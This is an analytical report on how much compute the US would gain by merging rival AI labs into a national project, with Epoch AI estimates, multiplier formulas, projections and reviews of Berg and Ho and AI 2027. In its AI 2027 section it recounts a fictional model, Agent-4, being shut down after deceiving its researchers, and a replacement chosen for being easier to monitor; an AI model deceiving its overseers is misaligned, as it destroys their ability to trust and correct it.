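# Merging Rival AI Labs into One National Project: How Large Is the One-Time Compute Gain?

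## What a merger of AI labs would and would not multiply

A national AI project is an AI development effort that a government directs, whatever its legal form. In some proposals and forecasts, the United States creates one by combining competing AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The combined project would have far more compute (computing capacity for training, running and experimenting with AI models) than any of its members had before. The gain would come only once, because a government that has merged all its domestic labs has none left to add.

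Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wide audience in 2024. OpenAI fired him that April, and he then published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, and started an investment fund, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In the essay's chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

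The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) used similar language that November. Its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The report proposed two specific steps, neither of which requires labs to merge. The executive branch would get funding and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and suppliers would have to treat AI orders as "DX" rated, the highest priority in the US system for defense orders.

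### What labs use compute for

Labs divide their compute between research and development (R&D) and inference, which means running finished models for customers. The best-known use of R&D compute is the final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases. Before that run starts, the lab runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases.

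Those preparations cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, and final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of their R&D compute spending, respectively. The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. The figures are also in dollars, though FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a chip) would be a better measure. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

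*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. Epoch AI also estimates from press reports on Anthropic's finances that the company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which suggests a somewhat heavier tilt towards research.

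Rival labs use much of their compute to serve customers, and a merged project could redirect that compute only by serving them less. The size of a lab's largest training run is also a poor measure of what the lab could do, because the lab chooses how much compute to put into it. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI thinks the total for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, since the company's R&D compute budget was growing from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. A lab that uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final runs could train a considerably larger model without a merger, by running fewer experiments. It therefore makes sense to compare all the compute that one project controls before and after a merger.

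The compute available to a country's largest project can matter more than the country's total. Suppose one country has 100 units of compute in four labs, the largest of which holds 40, and another country has 50 units in a single project. The first country can serve more customers and run more AI systems overall, but the second can train a larger model and try more ideas in one research effort, because the first country's labs each train their own models and keep many of their results from one another. Denain and Wu note that some results leak through publications, rumours, and rivals that train on a leading model's output, but separate labs still repeat a good deal of each other's work.

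### The consolidation multiplier

Effective compute, the usual measure of progress, is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of roughly 3.2 each, or ten together.

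A merger acts first on the physical part. The consolidation multiplier, M, is the compute that the merged project can use, divided by what the leading project had just before. The leading project is the single developer with the most capable AI at that point, and integrable compute is the part of its rivals' compute that the merged project could in practice redirect:

M = (leader's compute + integrable compute) ÷ leader's compute

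The four invented labs now have 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, and the lab with 40 is the leader. If the merged project can use all 100 units, M is 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5. If it can use only half of the rivals' 60 units, M falls to 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75.

M depends on how compute is split among the labs, not on the total, so doubling every lab's compute leaves M unchanged. Merging four equal labs gives an M of 4, while a leader that already holds 70 of the 100 units gains a factor of only 1.4. The baseline also matters. The merged project would have ten times the compute of the smallest lab in the example, but this comparison is of little interest because the smallest lab was not setting the pace.

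To judge whether 2.5 is a lot, it helps to turn it into time. If compute ordinarily grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it has grown by g to the power t. Setting that equal to M and solving for t gives the time equivalent, which is how long ordinary growth would have taken to deliver the same gain:

t = ln M ÷ ln g

With fourfold annual growth, t is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 4, or 0.92 ÷ 1.39, which is 0.66 years. The gain from the merger in the example therefore equals about eight months of growth.

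| Units held by the four labs | Rivals' compute the project can use | M | Time equivalent at 4× a year | Time equivalent at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | all | 2.5 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | half | 1.75 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | all | 4 | 12 months | 15 months |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | all | 1.4 | 3 months | 4 months |

Some evidence supports the fourfold rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. More recent evidence is about spending. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. Computing power should grow somewhat faster than spending, since each new generation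 of chips provides more computing power per dollar.

The faster compute would have grown anyway, the less time a merger saves, so the answer depends on which kind of growth is counted. In physical compute, a 2.5-fold gain saves eight months. In effective compute, which grows tenfold a year at Aschenbrenner's 2024 rates, the same gain saves ln 2.5 ÷ ln 10 years, or a little under five months, because better algorithms would have supplied part of it in the meantime.

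### A higher level, the same growth

Suppose the leader in the example stays independent and its compute quadruples every year, from 40 units to 160 and then to 640. The merged project, growing at the same rate, goes from 100 to 400 to 1,600. It always has 2.5 times the compute the leader would have had, and it reaches any given size eight months earlier. This lead stays constant because the merger raises compute once and doesn't change its growth rate.

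Afterwards, the supply of new chips and the pace of research set the slope, which could even flatten. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year partly because the company has been taking a larger share of a world stock that roughly tripled in 2025. Two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

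A merger uses up some of that headroom in one step. In the worst case, the merged project's compute would triple each year from the start, while the independent leader's would have kept quadrupling. The 2.5-fold advantage would then shrink to 1.9 after one year and 1.4 after two, and would disappear shortly after the third. The slowdown would probably be milder than this, because Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A project that had absorbed every American lab could therefore still take capacity from other users.

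Compute also moves between rivals without any merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that converts mixed chips into a number of Nvidia H100 processors). The deal also covers part of a second site and costs up to $15 billion a year. If the leading lab rents compute from a rival, each such deal raises its share and lowers the M a later merger could deliver.

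A jump in the level of compute can also change the growth rate in one way. If more compute lets researchers, or AI systems doing research, improve algorithms faster, effective compute grows faster for a time. How much faster is a question for models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

### Merging, spending and state control

The phrase "AI Manhattan Project" covers several policies. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) separated three features: the US government starts the project, private AI resources are pooled in it, and investment in compute reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks (0.4% and 0.8%, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today). They expected the full package to bring compute scaling forward by about two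 years, and consolidation alone by about one. Others use the phrase more loosely. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the present AI race, which is between separate companies, "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

Each of the three can happen without the others. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects through the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up science with AI. These projects receive public money under public direction without any labs merging. The total is also far less than the $50 billion that OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026.

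State ownership can also leave the labs separate. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). If the government owned shares in all three companies but let them keep competing, M would be exactly 1. Even full nationalisation would not necessarily merge them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants to take a dangerous technology out of the hands of oligarchs, which a state could do with one lab or with five.

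Even when a government adopts several of these policies at once, their effects can be calculated separately. Suppose it merges the four labs in the example and also buys another 100 units. The project now has 200 units, five times what the leader had. The merger contributed a factor of 2.5 and the spending a factor of 2. At fourfold annual growth, the merger is worth about eight months and the spending six, for a total of 14. Crediting the whole fivefold increase to the merger would overstate its effect by a factor of two. Unlike the merger, the spending can be repeated every year, which would keep growth higher for as long as the budget and the chip supply allow.

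### Forms a merger could take

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected the labs, the large cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture, perhaps through contracts like those the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not expect literal nationalisation. The legal form affects M because it determines how much compute a single management can reassign.

Under full ownership, one organisation takes over the labs with their staff, models and methods, and M can approach its ceiling of 2.5 in the example. Even then, the new owner might not own many chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a buyer would acquire rental contracts. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are divisions of companies that own enormous numbers of chips and need many of them for other business.

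In a consortium, the labs remain separate companies and each commits part of its resources, so the gain can be surprisingly small. If all four labs in the example commit half of their compute, the joint project has 50 units, only 1.25 times what the leader had alone, and the time equivalent drops to about two months. A consortium comes near the ceiling only if its members commit nearly all their resources, and it then differs from full ownership mainly in legal form.

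A government might instead make the rivals sell or lease their compute to the leader, if the law allowed it. The Colossus 1 deal is a voluntary transfer of this kind. M could again reach 2.5, but the leader would not gain the rivals' researchers or unpublished methods.

The labs could also share research and keep their chips. M would then stay at 1, and any gain would come from algorithmic efficiency, the other half of effective compute. A lab that learned a method twice as efficient as its own would double its effective compute. Sharing algorithms has an advantage over pooling hardware because four labs can use the same algorithm at the same time, while a lab that gives a chip to the merged project can no longer use it.

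## Who holds AI compute, and how much a merger could gather

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A lab can depend heavily on renting. Anthropic had signed leases that had not yet begun, worth more than 600 times what it spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

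M must therefore be calculated from the compute each lab can use, whoever owns it. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five American developers it believes have the most compute. The latest complete figures are for the end of 2025, so they are nearly a year old.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
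| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |
| Total | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | |

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running. The five labs used 6.1 million, or 38% of those running.

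No one has published a full breakdown of the other 62%. Google and Meta hold a good part of it. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs its Gemini models for companies. Meta uses roughly half of its chips for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and these support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Some of the remainder goes to smaller AI developers, to companies that run freely downloadable models such as DeepSeek's, and to AI models for images, sound, biology and robotics.

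### How the counts are made

Epoch AI estimates the world total from the revenue that chip makers report. It uses analysts' estimates to work out how many chips were sold, then converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform with that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). In January 2026, the total stood at just over 15 million H100-equivalents, and the chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

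The largest uncertainty in the estimate of running compute is how long chips take to go into use after they are sold. If the delay is three months, 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it is six months, 12 million were.

Estimates of individual labs' compute use very different kinds of evidence, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI bought Nvidia models in the same proportions as the rest of the market. The mix matters because a newer GB200 chip draws about 1.4 times as much power as an H100, counting its share of the server, and does about 2.5 times as many operations. This method gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill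 gives 1.64 million, which is close enough to give some confidence in the estimate.

Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity, so the estimate relies mostly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from a competitor. A campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana provides a partial check. It held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere.

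The estimate for Google DeepMind takes more steps, two of which are guesses. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 3.4 million were running. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of the half used for cloud and 57% of the half used internally. That averages to 46%, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The estimate for Meta uses a similar method. It starts with about 1.7 million running chips, assigns perhaps 52% of them to the AI lab, and adds a small amount of rented capacity.

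SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, because most of its compute was at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has published chip counts for both. Where company statements leave gaps, Epoch AI uses satellite images. Cooling equipment on a roof shows roughly how much power a building can use, and blurred fan blades show that the equipment is running.

### What a merged project could redirect

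OpenAI used half of its 2025 compute for R&D, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. At the 2024 ratio, final training runs would have needed about a tenth of that. Epoch AI suggests an R&D figure of around 1 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind, based mainly on the nearly $17 billion that Alphabet reported for shared AI research in 2025. That sum also includes staff, data and some unrelated costs, so the estimate is rough.

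Anthropic has shifted its compute spending further towards research. Serving customers took about 40% of that spending in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it took less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

A national project could also take the other third, but the customers it serves pay for the research. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion and its compute cost $5.6 billion. If the project stopped serving customers, it would lose the revenue but still owe the bills. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, had reached $900.9 billion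 by November, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September. A government would have to take over these payments or break the contracts.

Some of the contracts are easy to end, so a merged project could lose compute. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, the first from January 2027 and the second from March (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The project could therefore lose these chips within months if SpaceX stayed out of the merger. The notice terms would hardly matter if SpaceX joined, because the chips would belong to the project either way.

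Other services have users that a government would be reluctant to cut off. In a letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, mentioned organisations that defend against cyberattacks and national security researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer (Lehane, 2026). Lehane urged the government to secure far more compute for such work, and OpenAI would profit if it did. Still, a national project that took compute away from cyber defence would harm one of the interests it was meant to protect.

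The labs may not control another part of their compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and serving those customers probably takes about 10% of Anthropic's total compute. Anthropic pays for this compute but may not be able to switch it to research.

### Three values of M for the United States

The broadest measure compares all American AI compute with the leader's. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. Applied to the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, that gives 12 million. With OpenAI as the leader:

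M = 12.0 million ÷ 1.743 million = 6.9

If only 12 million were running worldwide, the American part would be 9 million and M would be 5.2.

A narrower measure counts only the five frontier labs:

M = (1.743 + 1.583 + 1.190 + 0.996 + 0.615) ÷ 1.743 = 6.127 ÷ 1.743 = 3.5

The last measure compares research compute with research compute. OpenAI had about 0.87 million H100-equivalents for R&D and DeepMind about 1.0 million. Anthropic spent 60% of its 2025 compute budget on R&D, which suggests 0.72 million. Meta and SpaceXAI have published no split. If each used half of its compute for research, they had 0.50 and 0.31 million:

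M = (0.87 + 1.00 + 0.72 + 0.50 + 0.31) ÷ 0.87 = 3.40 ÷ 0.87 = 3.9

Meta and SpaceXAI have fewer AI customers than OpenAI, so half may be too low an estimate of the share of their compute that goes to research. If they used all of it for research, M would be 4.8.

| Measure | Merged compute (million H100-equivalents) | Leader's compute (million) | M | Time equivalent at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
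| All US AI compute | 12.0 | 1.74 | 6.9 | 17 months |
| Five frontier labs | 6.13 | 1.74 | 3.5 | 11 months |
| Research compute of the five labs | 3.40 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 12 months |

The middle figure, 3.5, is the fairest for a merger. To reach 6.9, the government would have to merge the labs and also requisition chips, on a wartime scale, from cloud customers, advertisers and thousands of firms that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

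The case for the research measure is stronger, because the project would exist to do research and customers could keep their services. But its inputs are weak, and labs can change the split between research and services at any time. OpenAI could have doubled its research compute in 2025 without a merger by shutting down ChatGPT. The choice between the two narrower measures matters little. All the labs, including the leader, have customers to serve, so excluding that compute shrinks both the numerator and the denominator. Dividing the five labs' total compute by the leader's research compute alone would be a mistake, because half of the resulting 7.0 comes from closing down services.

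A 3.5-fold gain equals about eleven months of growth at the fourfold annual rate, close to the one-year gain that Berg and Ho expected from consolidation.

This figure is an upper limit for these five labs, since it assumes that the project can use every chip and that an H100-equivalent is equally useful whatever the make of chip. Epoch AI warns that chips have different strengths, and the project would lose some capacity in combining them.

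Uncertainty in the compute estimates changes M by about as much as the choice of measure does. If the other estimates are right, M was 4.5 with OpenAI's compute at the low end of its estimated range and 3.0 with it at the high end. If DeepMind's compute was at the top of its range, DeepMind had the most of any lab, and M measured against DeepMind was 2.8.

M depends just as much on which lab is counted as the leader and which labs merge. The lab with the most capable AI may not have the most chips. If Anthropic had been the leader at the end of 2025, M would have been 6.127 ÷ 1.190, or 5.1. A government might also merge fewer labs. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic alone had 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which gives an M of 2.6 and a time equivalent of eight months.

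How much Google and Meta would have to hand over is harder to determine. If the merger took all of their running chips, including those that serve cloud customers and advertising, M would rise to at most 5.0. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because Anthropic already rents some of Google's chips and the sum counts them twice.

### Why a later merger would probably add less

In 2025 the five labs' compute grew 4.2-fold while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. As a result, the broadest measure, the ratio of American compute to OpenAI's, fell from about 13 at the end of 2024 to 8.6 at the end of 2025. Both figures assume a constant American share of 75% and count chips sold, because there is no good figure for chips running at the end of 2024. The 8.6 is higher than the 6.9 for running chips because it includes chips still waiting to be installed.

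The five-lab measure, M, changed little, and the data are too poor to show whether it rose or fell. With OpenAI as the leader, M was 3.8 at the end of 2024 and 3.5 a year later. But Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's cloud bill that the company had 506,000 H100-equivalents of compute in 2024, compared with 386,000 in the table. With that estimate, M was 3.1 in 2024 and has since risen.

Anthropic pushed this measure up in 2025 by catching up a little, with growth of 5.7-fold against OpenAI's 4.5-fold.

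Figures for the end of 2026 are only forecasts. Epoch AI cites outside analysts who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by then, and thinks this would mean about another fourfold rise in computing power. OpenAI would then have around 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic a similar number. If DeepMind and Meta only tripled their computing power, in line with world growth, they would have about 4.7 and 3.0 million. SpaceXAI might have 1.5 million, because its parent, SpaceX, now rents out so much capacity. On top of its deals with Anthropic, SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, for $920 million a month from October. The total for the five labs would be 23.2 million, and 23.2 ÷ 7 gives an M of 3.3.

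We can extend the same calculation beyond 2026 by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic each quadruple their compute every year, while the other three labs, and the country as a whole, triple theirs.

| End of year | All US compute ÷ leader's | Five labs' compute ÷ leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (estimate) | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 2026 (projection) | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 2027 (projection) | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 2028 (projection) | 2.9 | 2.7 |

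By the end of 2028 the two columns are nearly equal, because the five labs would be using nearly all the AI compute in the country. A merger then would multiply the leader's compute by less than three, though it would gather far more chips than a merger in 2025. M cannot fall below 2 as long as two labs are tied for the most compute.

These projections rely on growth rates drawn from only a year or two of data, which is a weak basis for a trend. The direction of the trend is less doubtful than its speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of fast AI progress, also projected that compute would concentrate in the leading companies. A slump in funding or a shortage of power at the leaders' sites could interrupt this concentration. M would also rise if Meta or Google gave its AI lab a much larger share of the company's chips, since that would add to the rivals' compute.

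### The same calculation for China

China has less compute to gather. The United States hosts about three quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5%, which leaves roughly 20%, or 3.2 million H100-equivalents, for China and everyone else. Suppose China has half of that, 1.6 million, and its leading lab uses a quarter of the Chinese total. The leader then has 0.4 million:

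M = 1.6 million ÷ 0.4 million = 4

Those two assumptions are illustrative, because there is no count of Chinese labs comparable to the American one. In this example, the Chinese leader would gain proportionally more from a merger than OpenAI would, but the merged project would have 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Even if China held the whole 3.2 million, its project would be about half the size of the five American labs combined. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would add to these totals, as would smuggled chips, which Epoch AI does not model explicitly.

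Single sites show the same gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's larger site near Memphis, which had about 1.1 million by mid-2026. The Horinger estimate comes largely from satellite images of buildings and cooling towers, together with company disclosures and the known efficiency of Huawei's chips. The gap is partly due to lower efficiency, as Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, around half of what Epoch AI assumes for a typical recent mix of Nvidia chips.

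The gap is not closing quickly. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 and Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million by early 2027. Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

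## Published scenarios and their arithmetic

Published estimates of the compute gain from merging US AI labs range from a factor of 2.5 to 5. They are calculated from assumptions, because no government has tried such a merger. The higher figure comes from Berg and Ho's July 2025 analysis, and the lower one from a fictional scenario published in April 2025. A group led from Oxford has also proposed that middle powers pool their compute, though none of those countries has a leading lab.

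### A training run of 2e29 FLOP

Berg and Ho used two methods to estimate the largest training run a US national project could complete by the end of 2027. Both gave about 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros), roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times what xAI used for Grok 3, the largest run they knew of.

One route starts from a budget. The project gets $244 billion a year for three years, the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP, and spends 80% of it on hardware. In 2025 each dollar spent on H100s bought 22 billion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and Berg and Ho assumed that this would improve by 30% a year. Three years of purchases then add up to:

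0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 2.2e10 = 1.7e22 operations per second

That is the peak speed of about 17 million H100s. The project runs all of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. In practice the chips reach 40% of their peak, and computing with 8-bit numbers doubles their speed:

1.7e22 × 8.64e6 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2e29 FLOP

The other route starts from the chips American companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue, which implied hardware costs of about $230 billion a year, and added the $99 billion of hardware already in use. The total came to 27 million H100-equivalents, which they calculated could perform 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. With the 40% and the 8-bit numbers from the budget route, the same 27 million chips would perform 1.9e29 FLOP, which is closer to the headline figure.

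The two annual sums are nearly equal, and the $230 billion is private money that Berg and Ho expected companies to spend without any national project. The Nvidia route therefore needs hardly any extra spending. Its training run is so large because one project gets every AI chip in the country and uses them all on a single model for 100 days.

### How much of it is the merger

In a footnote, Berg and Ho estimate the effect of the merger alone. They assume that the government can't speed up the supply of power and that the project puts the same fraction of its compute into its largest run as labs do now. Consolidation would still multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5. If compute grows fourfold a year, that equals 12 to 14 months of growth, which matches the "about a year" in their text.

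The two years that Berg and Ho expected from the whole programme amount to a factor of 16 at fourfold annual growth. Dividing by 4 to 5 leaves a factor of 3.2 to 4, or 10 to 12 months, for everything else. Most of that is meant to come from spending. They also expected the government to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to get power plants built sooner.

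However, some of the remainder comes from putting every chip into one run, which any lab could do without a merger or a subsidy.

Berg and Ho do not show how they arrived at a multiplier of 4 to 5. If they meant all American compute, about 75% of the world's, the leader must have held 15% to 19% of the world total. OpenAI held about 11% of running compute at the end of 2025. For a leader of that size, a multiplier of 4 to 5 would require 44% to 54% of the world's compute, which is more than the five frontier labs had but less than the United States had.

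### What has been built since July 2025

The chips have arrived faster than Berg and Ho expected. About 12 million H100-equivalents were running in the United States at the end of 2025. If that number has tripled in 2026, as the world's stock did in 2025, it passed 27 million around September, more than a year earlier than they projected. One reason is that they counted only Nvidia's chips and left out Google's, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

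Private spending now also exceeds the imagined public budget. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, or about 3% of US GDP. An Apollo-sized programme of $244 billion would now add about a quarter to what companies spend. It would have added a much larger share in 2025, so the part of the two-year gain that depends on public money has shrunk.

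The power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho estimated that their 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. The compute supplement to AI 2027 allows 550 watts for each H100-equivalent bought in 2027, and at that rate the same chips would need about 15 gigawatts. Part of the difference seems to arise because Berg and Ho scaled the chips' power down to 40% along with their output, although a chip running at 40% of its peak output draws well over 40% of its peak power. The mistake matters mainly if the project needs everything on one site. It does not affect the factor of 4 to 5, which assumes no new power.

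Training runs have not grown as much as the supply of chips. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 1e26 FLOP each, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That limit is a quarter of what xAI used for Grok 3 and one two-thousandth of Berg and Ho's run. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows the first pass over text, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

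The labs could have trained much larger models than they did. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have delivered 1.2e28 FLOP in 100 days, and the compute of all five labs would have delivered 4.2e28. If the five have the 23 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026, a merged project could reach 1.6e29 FLOP, close to the headline figure and a year early. It probably would not choose to, given how the labs use their compute now.

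Berg and Ho acknowledged other weaknesses. A very large run needs smaller trial runs first, and these take time no matter how many chips a project has. A war over Taiwan might be among the conditions that lead to a national project, and it would cut off the supply of chips. They also left out the effect of such large purchases on chip prices. Most of these objections concern the spending and the very large run. A merger that only reassigned existing chips would avoid the price problem and would still have those chips during a blockade of Taiwan.

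### AI 2027's merger of the American labs

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional month-by-month account of fast AI progress. The leading American developer is an invented company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, and the American labs merge in only one of them.

In August 2027, before the split, the White House considers using the DPA to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. Officials keep the plan in reserve in case America's lead is threatened.

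The threat arrives in November because OpenBrain shut down its best model, Agent-4, after researchers caught it deceiving them. Agent-4 made AI research go 70 times as fast as it would without AI help. Its replacement, Safer-1, makes it go only 20 times as fast, but is easier to monitor because it reasons in plain English. The merger is meant to protect OpenBrain's lead while it works with the weaker model, so some of the extra compute makes up for speed that OpenBrain gave up for safety.

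The arithmetic is short:

M = 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5

American companies together hold about 70% of the world's compute, which would give an M of 3.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that 20 of those 70 points were out of reach. Some of these chips sit in small, scattered clusters, and others run critical applications. Some would also be too hard to collect and secure against foreign spies, a difficulty that a count of chips doesn't measure.

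The supplement projects that by the end of 2027 OpenAI, which stands in for the leader, will use 20% of the world's AI compute, Google's AI lab 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's lab 6%. The four rivals would together have 45%. OpenBrain gains 30 percentage points, two thirds of the rivals' share, which is consistent with the statement that the companies sell it "most of their compute".

The time this saves depends on how fast compute grows. In the supplement's forecast, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, while the world's stock grows 2.25-fold. At the leader's rate, a 2.5-fold gain saves nine months. If the leader could no longer increase its share of the world's stock, its compute would grow at the slower rate, and the same merger would save 14 months.

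So far the supplement's numbers have held up fairly well. It projected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and chip makers had sold about 20 million. It put the leading company's share of world compute at 9% around the end of 2025, when OpenAI actually had 11%, and at 14% for the year from April 2026. Current forecasts for OpenAI imply about 15% at the end of 2026. A 20% share for the leader at the end of 2027 is therefore a reasonable guess, though the total stock has grown faster than the supplement assumed.

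### The deal with the rival executives

In a note to the August plan, Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that if the rival chief executives resisted, the president's seizure of their chips would be a "huge political and legal nightmare", so their solution is to include the executives in the plan.

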